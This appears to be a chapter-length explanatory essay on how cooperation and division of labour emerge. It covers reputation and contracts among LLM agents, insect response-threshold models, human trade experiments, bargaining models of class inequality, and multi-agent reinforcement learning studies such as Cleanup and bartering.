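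A learner can thus discover from its own rewards how to help others based on reputation, if those around it already respond to reputation. These experiments don't show several learners developing a reputation system together. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which simpler learners did not develop cooperation from scratch, but needed either some agents with fixed strategies or an added internal reward. A learner that understands reputation may also exploit it. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents using stern judging, a learner using the new method learned to defect against partners in good standing to collect the highest payoff.

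### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, mediators and contracts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

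A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate but defects if only one does. Two players who delegate then get 2 points each, while a player who stays out and defects gets only 1, because the mediator defects too.

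A contract changes the payoffs by making players compensate one another. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, it keeps 1 instead of 3, so cooperating is better when the partner cooperates. Cooperating is also better when the partner defects, because the compensation gives the cooperator 2 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

The table below shows scores averaged across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the scores after selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and used the replicator equation to increase the share of the models that earned more.

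| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not available |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | Not available |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, even though Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of them can support full cooperation in equilibrium. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2, so full cooperation in equilibrium requires at least a 50 per cent chance of another round, and the actual chance was 80 per cent. Agents need information about a partner's past partners to recognise justified refusals to cooperate, but giving them more of it didn't help and may have made things worse.

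The models usually punished defectors but rarely rewarded cooperators. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. But agents lacked a record only in the first round, so the difference could partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.

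The result looks very different from ALIGN's, but the experiments differed in several ways, as the next table shows.

| Study | What agents know about a partner | Some agents made cooperative? | Length of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Recent gifts, traced back up to three rounds | No | 12 rounds |
| Zhu and colleagues | All public messages, plus own experience | No | Known end or described as endless |
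| Ren and colleagues | Own experience and gossip | Yes | Until cooperation levelled off |
| *The Reciprocity Gradient*, main experiment | Ratings from past recipients | Yes, one with a fixed strategy | Random |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Actions in the last three rounds | No | 80% chance of another round |

ALIGN's agents read explicit praise and criticism, while Tewolde and colleagues gave theirs a list of past actions to interpret. ALIGN's populations also consisted of copies of one model, which probably made it easier for the agents to agree on how to treat a defector. An agent in a mixed population can be less sure that others will reward good conduct, and uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 per cent of the explanations the models wrote under reputation. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

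Without a mechanism, selection by payoff made cooperation rarer, because other models exploited GPT-4o until it disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection made cooperation more common, because the models that could sustain it did best. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate a post-selection score for the reputation mechanism, because agents changed partners within each game and payoffs didn't belong to particular pairings. It is therefore unknown whether cooperation based on reputation would survive the same selection among these models.

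Mediators and contracts are also partly designed by the experimenters. The agents proposed the terms and voted on them, but the experimenters' software carried them out, so no agent could refuse to pay compensation or overrule the mediator. Outside the laboratory, a platform, a court or some other enforcer would have to carry out the terms. Repeated interaction needs no enforcer, and after selection it worked almost as well as mediators and contracts.

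## How identical individuals become specialists

Agents willing to cooperate still have to settle who does what, like the two speakers whose phone call cut out. Insect colonies have to divide many tasks among many workers, and no insect assigns the work.

An individual's response threshold is the level of demand for a task at which it becomes likely to take up that task. *Ants in a Labyrinth* (Richardson, Christensen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of honeybees cooling their nest. The bees most sensitive to heat have the lowest thresholds, so they start fanning their wings first. This usually lowers the temperature before it reaches the other bees' thresholds, so a few sensitive bees do most of the fanning.

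### Fixed thresholds

Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg built a model on this idea in 1996. In each time step, an idle worker that encounters a task takes it up with probability

*s*²/(*s*² + *θ*²)

where *s* is the demand for the task and *θ* is the worker's threshold. When demand is 500, the probability is 0.96 for a worker with a threshold of 100, 0.50 for one with a threshold of 500 and 0.24 for one with a threshold of 900. The most sensitive of these workers is then about four times as likely to take up the task as the least sensitive. At a demand of 100, it is about 40 times as likely, because it takes up the task half the time and the least sensitive worker only about 1 per cent of the time.

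Work then lowers demand. In each time step, demand changes by

δ − α × (share of the colony doing the task)

where δ is how fast demand grows and α is how effective the work is. If too few workers respond, demand rises until less sensitive workers join in. If too many respond, demand falls, and workers that stop are less likely to start again. With δ = 1 and α = 3, demand holds steady when a third of the colony is doing the task.

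That third doesn't depend on the thresholds, which affect only which workers do the task and how high demand gets. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* treats this as a drawback of the model, because a colony that would do better with a different split of workers can't easily evolve one by changing its thresholds.

The model's main test was a set of 1984 experiments on *Pheidole* ants, which have small workers called minors and larger ones called majors. Minors normally outnumber majors by between 3 to 1 and 20 to 1, depending on the species, and do most of the routine work. In three species, the experimenter removed minors until majors outnumbered them. Within an hour, the majors were 15 to 30 times as active and performed up to 4.5 times as many kinds of behaviour. They went back to normal about as quickly once the minors returned.

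Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998) showed that fixed thresholds can account for these observations. If majors have higher thresholds than minors, the minors normally keep demand too low for majors to respond, and removing the minors lets demand rise until the majors do. But majors also turn away from minors they meet near the brood, so they may be reacting to the minors themselves as well as to unmet demand.

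A more recent experiment found clearer limits to what response thresholds can explain. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked 120 colonies of clonal raider ants, some of which mixed two genotypes, two ages or two body sizes in equal numbers. If the two types differed only in their thresholds, they should behave more differently together than apart, because the more sensitive type would get to the work first. Ants of different sizes did, but mixing ages made no difference, and ants of different genotypes became more alike. The researchers could reproduce all these patterns in a model only if adults also differed in how efficiently they worked and larvae in how much care they demanded.

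### Thresholds that change with experience

The fixed-threshold model assumes that workers differ from the start, so it can't explain how identical workers come to specialise. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg let thresholds change with experience in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998). In their main example, a worker's threshold for a task falls by 10 for each unit of time it spends on the task and rises by 1 for each unit it doesn't, within a range of 1 to 1,000. The threshold falls overall if the worker spends more than one eleventh of its time on the task.

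In a simulation of five workers and two tasks, every threshold started at 500. Small random differences in what each worker encountered were enough to make them specialise. A worker that happened to do more of one task became more sensitive to it and so did it more often. Its work also lowered demand for that task, so the others had less reason to do it and their thresholds for it rose.

Three workers ended up specialising in task 1, each spending about 55 per cent of their time on it, and two in task 2, each spending about 80 per cent. All five spent only about 5 per cent of their time on the other task, too little to stop their thresholds for it from rising. Despite the uneven split, each task received the same total amount of work, equivalent to 1.75 full-time workers.

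Chance differences also grow in the naming game, but they end up making everyone alike because each use of a name encourages others to use it. When workers divide tasks, one worker's effort on a task discourages others from doing it, so the workers become different.

Whether workers specialise depends on how quickly they forget. Theraulaz and colleagues varied the forgetting rate in colonies of 100, keeping the sum of the learning and forgetting rates at 11. Workers divided the tasks between them only when the forgetting rate was between 0.4 and 2. Above 2, thresholds rose again too quickly for anyone to specialise. Below 0.4, thresholds hardly rose at all, so all the workers became highly sensitive and differed little.

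The researchers also simulated an experiment that could tell learned thresholds from fixed ones. They removed the 50 task 1 specialists from a colony of 100 and returned them later. After about 1,700 time units, some of the remaining workers had become task 1 specialists, but they gave up the role when the original specialists came back. If the absence lasted more than about 3,700 time units, some of the replacements kept the role permanently, because their habits had become strong and the returning workers had lost their old ones.

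With fixed thresholds, the replacements would always go back to their previous work. Ageing, the main rival explanation, could not easily explain the change either if older workers permanently took over the task of young specialists who had been removed. Theraulaz and colleagues cite an experiment on the wasp *Polistes instabilis*, in which replacements for removed water collectors appeared only after a delay. The delay fits the model but doesn't show whether the wasps' thresholds had changed.

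### When specialising pays

In the five-worker simulation, practice made workers more willing to do a task but no better at it, so the colony would have got just as much done if they had all split their time evenly. Fewell and Page (1999), in *The emergence of division of labour in forced associations*, observed division of labour even among normally solitary ant queens that they had made to live together. They proposed that differences in sensitivity are enough to produce it.

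Natural selection favours specialists, however, only if they bring some advantage. The best-known source is an accelerating return, where doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. Cooper, Frost and colleagues, in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, give two reasons why returns might accelerate. A task may require a large investment before it produces anything, or two tasks may interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that capture nitrogen.

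Suppose that two workers each have one unit of effort. Their group needs both of its tasks done, so its success is the product of the two tasks' outputs. The table shows the group's success when a worker's effort *e* produces accelerating, constant or diminishing returns.

| Output from effort *e* | Both split their effort evenly | One worker on each task | Each picks one task at random |
|---|---|---|---|
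| *e*² (accelerating) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| *e* (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| √*e* (diminishing) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 on average |

Workers gain from specialising only in the top row. There, even workers that choose a task at random do better on average than generalists, although half the time they pick the same task and the group gets nothing.

Cooper and colleagues show that division of labour can also evolve without accelerating returns, when some individuals are already better placed for one task or when helpers direct their help towards the members that reproduce most. But this requires a way to coordinate who does what. If cells in a group took on roles at random, the benefit could disappear. Coordination would therefore have to evolve before or alongside division of labour, which may limit how often division of labour arises this way.

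Switching between tasks can also waste time. If each switch takes an hour, a worker that switches after every hour of work loses half its time. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) studied this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Division of labour evolved when switching was slow, and the organisms coordinated by communicating, by using their positions or by passing partly finished work to one another. When switching was very slow, many organisms lost the ability to do tasks alone.

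*Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization* (Cooper and West, 2018) likewise found that selection favours extreme specialists, some of which depend completely on others' help. In their model, division of labour usually evolves when specialising is much more efficient and the group has little internal conflict.

### Does it only work among relatives?

Ant colonies can easily keep conflict low because their workers are usually close relatives and often sterile. A sterile worker can pass on its genes only by helping relatives reproduce, so it has little to gain by avoiding a dangerous job that the colony needs done. The threshold models show how workers can divide tasks without a planner, but they don't give workers individual payoffs, so they can't show that self-interested agents would accept the result.

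Interests can also align for reasons other than kinship. García-Ruiz and Rubenstein (2026), in *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates*, modelled animals that help raise another's young but may later breed themselves. Helpers could defend the young, which lowered their own chance of survival, or do work such as feeding them, which made the helpers less competitive for a breeding position later. The breeder produced the most young when helpers did similar amounts of both.

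When helpers gained only by helping relatives, most left home, average group size was barely above one, and division of labour rarely evolved. It evolved more readily when living in a larger group improved each member's own survival, even if the members were unrelated, and it was most stable when helpers benefited in both ways. The result depends on the assumption that animals are safer in larger groups, which is true of many social species but not all.

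Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, set individual and group interests against each other. Their digital organisms lived in groups of up to 25, and each could earn a reward for one of five tasks. The reward let an organism run, and so copy itself, two to four times as fast, depending on the task. With only these individual rewards, groups performed an average of 0.8 of the five tasks. When the researchers also held regular contests and copied the groups that performed the widest variety of tasks, the average rose to 4.5. The average was still 3.7 when every task slowed the organism that did it.

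Some successful groups consisted of near-identical organisms, while others combined quite different lineages. In the mixed groups, organisms whose tasks earned higher rewards spent more time making each copy of themselves, so they didn't crowd out the rest. When the researchers stopped the group contests, most organisms stopped limiting their copying in this way.

Unrelated organisms can therefore divide labour if they succeed or fail together. But the experimenters imposed the contests, and the effect weakened when offspring could move to another group. When just 5 per cent moved, the average fell from 4.5 tasks to 3.0.

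### When each individual keeps its own payoff

If individuals don't share in the group's success, an unrewarding job may go undone even if the group badly needs it. Suppose ten villagers each choose between farming and guarding the crops. Guards protect everyone's harvest but earn little themselves.

| Guards | Each farmer gets | Each guard gets | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 20 |
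| 1 | 4 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 42 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 38 |

The village does best with two guards, and if the villagers took turns, each would average 4.2 points. But a guard gets 1 point and could get 4 by switching to farming while the other kept guarding. The remaining guard could then get 2 points instead of 1 by farming too. Everyone ends up farming for 2 points each, so dividing the work is a social dilemma. Ants following the threshold rule would respond to the growing need for guards, whereas villagers who learn from their own payoffs would learn to avoid guarding.

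Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, studied this problem with simulated learners. Each learner usually chose the role it estimated would bring the highest reward, based on its past rewards, and occasionally tried another. The researchers then added norms that specified how much a learner in one role should reward or punish a learner in another. They changed these norms at random and kept the changes that raised the group's average payoff after subtracting a small penalty for each extra rule.

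Under the norms that evolved, people in well-paid roles paid others to do necessary jobs that would otherwise have paid too little. Groups with these norms earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic learners. In the village, if each of the eight farmers gave up 0.75 points and the two guards shared the total, each farmer would get 4.25 points and each guard 4. A guard who went back to farming would then get only 3.25, because the village would have one guard fewer and the new farmer would have to make the payment too. The guards could also earn these points by selling their protection.

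Each farmer still has an incentive to let the others pay, since it would keep 0.75 points by doing so. Yaman and colleagues avoid this problem by making everyone follow the norm automatically, on the assumption that a metanorm already exists. The model therefore shows which payments would support a division of labour, but not why self-interested agents would make them. Their method for changing norms also assumes that groups with better norms outcompete others, although the simulation contains only one group.

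## Specialisation through exchange and bargaining

Where guards can sell their protection to farmers, people can divide work without a norm that makes them subsidise one another.

Suppose Ann and Bob each work ten hours a day and need equal numbers of red and blue items. In a day, Ann can make 40 red items or 20 blue ones, and Bob can make 20 red or 40 blue. Working alone, each makes about 13.3 pairs a day. If Ann makes only red items, Bob makes only blue ones and they swap 20 for 20, each has 20 pairs.

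This gain comes from *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less of one product to make another than someone else would. Ann gives up half a blue item to make a red one, while Bob gives up two. Trade would help them even if Bob were slower at everything. If he could make only 8 red or 16 blue items, they would have 18.7 pairs in total without trade, but could have 24 with it if Bob made only blue items and Ann made 24 red and 8 blue.

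But if Ann specialises before anyone trades with her, she has 40 red items and no pairs, and if she and Bob each make exactly what they need, they have nothing to swap. Exchange and specialisation therefore have to grow together, which they can do in small steps. If each moves one hour to their better product, Ann has 4 more red items and 2 fewer blue, and Bob has the reverse. Swapping 3 for 3 then gives each of them one extra pair. Every step requires some trust, because if Bob backs out of the swap, Ann has 2 fewer pairs than before.

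### Discovering trade in the laboratory

Crockett, Smith and Wilson (2006), in *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process*, tested whether people could build such an economy without instructions. Participants at separate computers formed virtual villages of two, four or eight people. Half needed three red items for every blue one, and the other half needed two blue items for every red one. Each type was better at making the colour it needed more of, with increasing returns. The first type's red output grew with production time to the power of 2.5, and the second type's blue output grew with the square of production time.

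| Earnings per period | Red specialists | Blue specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, time split as well as possible | 30 cents | 26 cents |
| Everyone specialised and trading | 90 cents | 80 cents |
| Specialised, but no trade | 0 | 0 |

Participants had to find out by trial how much they could make, and they didn't know what the others needed. Above all, the experimenters never mentioned that anyone could give items away. The instructions said only that participants would earn money from items moved to their own house. Participants could drag items around the screen with a mouse, and they shared a chat room.

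People in 16 of the 18 villages discovered that they could move items into each other's houses, and in 12 of those villages they discovered it within the first two periods. The two villages that never did had only two people each. Specialising was harder. The table shows the extent of specialisation near the end of the 40 periods. Specialists are people who spent at least 90 per cent of their time on the product in which they had a comparative advantage.

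| Village size | Specialists | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Almost 50% |
| 4 | 77% | About 50% |
| 8 | 22% | Just over 20% |

The average for pairs combines two very different outcomes. Three pairs specialised fully, and three earned about what they would have earned alone. Specialisation could come suddenly. In period 18 of one session, a player wondered whether the other could give them items. The two compared which colour each made faster, and by the next period both had specialised completely.

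Crockett and colleagues had expected larger villages to do better, because people could copy successful traders. But in a village of eight, only four of the seven possible partners are of the other type, and looking for a partner takes time away from building up trade with one. Almost every possible pair in these villages exchanged something at some point, yet most people went back to working alone. In some villages of four, two people of the same type settled into trading with each other, which left the other two without a suitable partner. Giving people a full table of what they could produce didn't noticeably help.

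Starting small helped. In another version, eight people began as four separate pairs. The experimenters merged them into two villages of four after 20 periods and into one village of eight ten periods later. Three of these six economies improved steadily towards full specialisation, two improved rapidly after the last merger and one never did. In one session, one pair discovered trade early, a second pair copied it soon after the first merger, and the remaining four people followed after the second. By the end, two thirds of participants were earning at least twice what they could have earned alone. All of them traded only with their original partner, so these economies were efficient without becoming a market.

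*Heuristic learning and the discovery of specialization and exchange* (Kimbrough, 2011) models this economy with agents that follow simple adaptive rules, calibrated to reproduce what people did in villages of eight. Under some settings, the agents also did better when small groups merged, so the advantage of starting small may not depend entirely on conversation.

### Trade at a distance and trade under threat of theft

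Participants in the original experiment could give goods away but couldn't take them. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) let anyone take other people's goods at no cost. Some groups still came to respect property. They did so when members organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Letting individuals pay for private protection made outcomes worse on average.

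The same researchers had earlier studied trade between three villages, where people needed a good available only abroad. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at developing the relationships this trade required (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2008, *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*).

The software agents in Kimbrough's *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2011) returned favours and kept changes that raised their earnings. This had been enough to imitate people when property was secure. But the simulations did not predict how people would respond to theft, because people came up with solutions that the agents' programming didn't allow for. An agent-based model that matches people's behaviour under one set of rules can therefore mislead when those rules change.

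### How a meaningless trait can assign roles

Ann and Bob could work out from their skills who should make what. Identical agents can't, as with the dropped phone call. Consider a job that needs one leader and one follower, with the leader getting the better deal:

| | Other leads | Other follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Follow** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If agents meet at random and all look alike, the population settles where leading and following earn the same average score, 0.75 points. At that point, three quarters of agents try to lead and one quarter follow, so only three pairs in eight complete the task.

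Now suppose half the agents wear green hats and half wear yellow ones. The hats have nothing to do with the job, but agents can see them and base their choices on them. If 80 per cent of greens happen to lead when they meet a yellow, a yellow gets 0.8 on average by following and 0.6 by leading. More yellows then follow, which makes leading more attractive to greens, until greens always lead and yellows always follow in mixed pairs. The opposite convention could have formed just as easily.

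Half of all meetings are between agents with different coloured hats, and these now always succeed. Meetings between agents with the same colour hat go as badly as before. Agents with green hats average 1.875 points overall, and those with yellow hats average 0.875. Both do better than the 0.75 they averaged without hats, but greens gain nine times as much. A yellow who tries to lead gets nothing from meeting a green, because the green leads too.

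Cailin O'Connor, in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), uses models like this to explain why so many societies divide work by gender. Agents who use gender to choose roles outperform those who don't, so the practice spreads, and it usually leaves one gender with the worse role. Two people who worked together repeatedly could take turns and average 2 points each. But taking turns is less attractive when people get better at a role by specialising in it, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The same people then keep the worse role, and the inequality accumulates.

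O'Connor also argues that gender exists to divide labour. Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, reply that a division into two types isn't especially good for this purpose. With three equally common eye colours, two thirds of random meetings are between people who differ, compared with half for two genders. With height, almost any two people differ, so the taller could always take one role. When they simulated a population that could use any of these traits, it settled on eye colour in 45 per cent of 1,000 runs, gender in about 30 per cent and height in about 25 per cent. If real societies nearly always use gender, this is more likely because people already noticed sex differences. This objection concerns where the categories come from and doesn't affect the explanation of unequal roles.

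### Bargaining between groups

In many divisions of labour, people also bargain over what they have produced. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates agents that meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent. If the two demands total no more than 100 per cent, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

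| Own payoff | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Agents follow a version of Young's adaptive play in which each agent responds to the demands of its own last few opponents, rather than to a sample of everyone's past choices.

When all agents look alike, they usually come to split the pie equally. They can also get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which some demand 70% of the pie and others 30%. Two agents that both demand 70% get nothing, while two that both demand 30% leave 40% unclaimed, so the average agent gets only about a quarter of a pie. An agent that has met only these two demands never does best by asking for 50%, so it has no reason to try an equal split. With ten agents, a memory of 13 encounters and one choice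 in ten made at random, populations took over 100,000 periods on average to leave this state.

Axtell and colleagues then marked 50 agents as dark and 50 as light, and let them remember which kind had made each demand. In some runs everyone still split equally. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally within their own group, but between groups darks demanded 70 and lights demanded 30. In a third, darks also dominated lights, who couldn't agree on a rule even among themselves. The two kinds of agent were otherwise identical, and darks came out ahead only by chance.

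Such a class system lasts because a light agent that asks a dark one for 50 gets nothing instead of 30. If more than two sevenths of lights, about 29 per cent, asked for 50, darks would average less than 50 by demanding 70 and would do better to ask for 50 themselves. But each light agent that asks for 50 loses by it until enough others join in, so only a run of accidents can end the system. Overturning an equal split takes more accidents, because an agent does better by asking for 30 only when over 40 per cent of its opponents demand 70. Equal division is therefore stochastically stable, but a society may not escape the class system within any realistic period. Even with only ten agents of each kind, escapes were too rare for Axtell and colleagues to measure how long the class system lasts.

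In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), O'Connor surveys later models in which the groups differ in more than appearance, for example in what each gets if bargaining fails. If darks received 20 instead of nothing, a failed deal would hurt them less, so 40 per cent of lights would have to hold out before darks did better by asking for 50. In simulations, the group with the better fallback tends to end up with the larger share. If that share makes the group richer, its fallback improves further and it stays ahead permanently.

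Being in a minority can also be a disadvantage. Minority members meet majority members more often than the reverse, so they learn sooner how to deal with them, often learning first to make the safe, low demand. The majority then learns to exploit this caution. O'Connor cites a 2021 experiment by Aydin Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups tended to lose out. But Watkins and Smead point out that slightly different payoffs give minorities the advantage, and that some of the worst real inequality, such as apartheid, favoured a powerful minority. In most cases, they find power and historical precedent more convincing explanations than group size.

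Conquest, slavery and violence hardly appear in these models. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that such "bloodless" explanations relieve oppressors of responsibility, but thinks it would be unfair to hold this against O'Connor, who claims to explain only part of the story. The simulations show that inequality between groups can arise without force, but they don't show how any particular inequality arose.

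### Learning from one's own group

Agents in the hat example responded to whom they were facing. *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification* (Henrich and Boyd, 2008) shows that lasting inequality can arise even if agents ignore whom they are facing, provided they learn mostly from members of their own group.

In their model, each person in two groups has either a high role, such as commerce, or a low one, such as herding. A pair with different roles produces a surplus *G*, and the person in the high role gets a share γ of it, which is at least half. A pair with the same role produces no surplus. People copy those who earn more, and a fraction *m* of each group moves to the other in each period, taking their roles with them. If everyone deals only with the other group, the groups become stratified when

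β*G*γ(1 − γ) > 2*m*

where β is how strongly a difference in earnings affects whom people copy. Suppose that one group happens to have slightly more people in high roles. Members of the other group then do better in low roles, so copying widens the difference. The left side of the condition is how fast this happens, and the right side is how fast mixing closes the gap.

With β = 0.01, a surplus of 50 and 70 per cent of it going to the high role, stratification occurs if fewer than 5.25 per cent of people move each period. Raising the surplus to 80 raises this limit to 8.4 per cent, so a more productive economy is more likely to become stratified. Giving the high role 90 per cent of a surplus of 50 lowers the limit to 2.25 per cent, so a more unequal split makes stratification less likely. When the high role pays this well, nine in ten people in both groups take it, which leaves few people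 in low roles for others to copy.

This model produces stratification only when more than half of all dealings are between the groups, and never when people meet at random across the whole population. Castes that trade with each other daily but marry and raise children separately might meet this condition. Henrich and Boyd apply the model to occupational castes of this kind in the Swat Valley in Pakistan.

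### Why unfair divisions last

Henrich and Boyd suggest that stratified societies may spread because they produce more. Without stratification, at most half of all pairs combine different roles, so at least half of the potential surplus is lost. A stratified society can capture nearly all of the potential surplus, which might help it win wars, grow faster or attract imitators. In the long run, this competition between societies would favour those that specialise but share the surplus more equally.

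Efficiency helps explain why roles exist, but it doesn't explain well who gets the worse one, because reversing the hats would produce just as much. The hat convention is also less efficient than having each pair toss a coin to decide who leads, which would give everyone an average of 2 points, more than even the greens get from hats alone. In the bargaining game, a 70–30 split uses as much of the pie as an equal one, so efficiency can't explain why the unequal split persists. The class system in which lights also fight among themselves persists too, even though it is wasteful.

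The laboratory villages provide evidence from people that a division of labour doesn't emerge just because it is efficient. Full specialisation would have roughly tripled earnings, but most people in villages of eight never fully specialised. By the end, few could have earned more by changing only their own production, which is the same reason that lights stay in an unfair division of labour.

If disadvantaged agents stay put because they can't escape alone, letting them change groups should change the outcome. O'Connor describes a 2021 model in which agents could adopt a different tag, and unfair outcomes disappeared because those who were doing badly joined those who were doing well. In the bargaining game, this wouldn't make the population worse off overall. In the leader game, agents would lose the signal they use to decide who leads, and everyone would drop back to 0.75 points, so the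 efficiency argument partly holds there. But movement between groups doesn't always reduce inequality. When Henrich and Boyd let people migrate towards the richer group, stratification arose under a wider range of conditions.

O'Connor concludes that moral education or anti-bias training may achieve little by itself, since a person who has been persuaded still does best by following the unfair convention. Many people have to change their behaviour at once, so she favours giving disadvantaged people places to meet and coordinate. Chinese families solved a similar problem when they pledged together to stop binding their daughters' feet, although both sides of those marriages stood to gain. Darks have no such reason to cooperate, so lights would have to refuse the unfair terms, and go without, until enough of them had joined.

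## Division of labour among learning AI agents

People in the virtual villages that Crockett and colleagues studied had to discover specialisation and trade, but they already knew what a swap was. Reinforcement-learning agents have to learn even that. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents could learn to barter in a simulated world of apple and banana trees.

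Half of the ten players in each game were "apple farmers" and half were "banana farmers". An apple farmer picked two apples straight away at a ripe apple tree, but at a banana tree it had only a 5 per cent chance per time step of picking two bananas. It earned 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers had the opposite abilities and rewards. An apple farmer could get 2 points by eating the fruit of one apple tree, or 16 by swapping both apples for bananas one for one. Even at the worst exchange rate the rules allowed, three apples for one banana, it got 2.7 points per apple by trading, compared with 1 by eating the apple.

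The agents consistently learned to trade, but only when the software carried out the exchange. They could advertise offers such as "one apple for two bananas", and when two nearby agents made compatible offers, the software swapped the fruit in a single step, so neither had to trust the other. Agents that could only drop fruit or hand it over did not learn to trade, since none had a reason to give before others had learned to give something back.

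The experimenters also decided what each agent was good at. According to Johanson and colleagues, identical agents learn to gather everything for themselves much more easily than they learn to trade, even when trading would earn them more. But on maps where apples and bananas were plentiful in different regions, each fruit became cheaper where it was abundant, and some agents learned to carry fruit between regions at a profit, a role nobody had assigned. These merchants earned more than agents that produced and sold fruit, but they could appear only after the others' trading had created a price difference.

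In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had earlier seen specialisation by skill in a simulation they built to test tax policies. Four agents gathered wood and stone, traded them for coins and built houses, using one unit of each material per house. Depending on its skill, an agent earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins per house. Without taxes, the two least skilled agents typically gave up building and sold materials, while the most skilled did little except build. The remaining agent built several houses early on and then switched to gathering. Ignoring the effort of building, the least and most skilled agents both gain if a house's materials sell for between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, but incomes in the simulation were still very unequal.

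All four agents ran on the same neural network but behaved differently because each observed its own skill and surroundings. The network could therefore learn a rule like "build if you are skilled, otherwise gather". Similarly, agents with coloured hats can all follow one convention and still take different roles.

### A river that somebody has to clean

Researchers often study cooperation among learning agents with a game called Cleanup, in which players share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Players earn points for eating apples but not for cleaning, so the group does best if some clean while others eat.

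This division of labour distributes rewards very unequally, because the cleaners make the harvest possible but get none of it. Like the village guards in the earlier example, each cleaner has an incentive to switch to the better-rewarded job, though the guards did earn 1 point each.

Johanson and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kevin McKee and colleagues of the game Cleanup. People cooperated successfully only when they could easily track who had contributed. Ordinary self-interested learning agents failed to cooperate whether or not they could identify one another. The agents behaved more like people once the researchers gave them a tendency based on competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to appear generous.

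*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, August 2026) trained seven small language models to play Cleanup. The models failed completely when they had to choose each movement. Qwen3 4B fired its cleaning beam 95.8 per cent of the time, even when facing away from the dirt, and never turned around. Mao and Perrault therefore let the models choose from larger actions, such as "clean this dirt" or "eat that apple", which an ordinary program carried out step by step.

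Each agent used the same underlying model plus its own small set of trainable weights, called an adapter. After training, teams of seven Qwen3 4B agents ate an average of 93 apples per game. Without being assigned roles, the agents had divided into three eaters, three cleaners that ate nothing and one helper that hardly moved. When all seven shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples, because the agents tended to all clean or all eat.

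Separate weights alone weren't enough to produce a division of labour. In a version where agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu of feasible ones, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate most changed from game to game.

The unequal shares of apples had no effect on training, however, because Mao and Perrault rewarded every agent for the team's total, so a cleaner got as much credit for each apple as the agent that ate it. The experiment shows that initially similar agents can divide tasks, but not that self-interested agents would accept the cleaning jobs. The researchers also checked the split into roles in only one training run. Across five runs with each of four small Qwen and Gemma models, average harvests ranged from 60 to 106 apples, and most models' results varied widely between runs.

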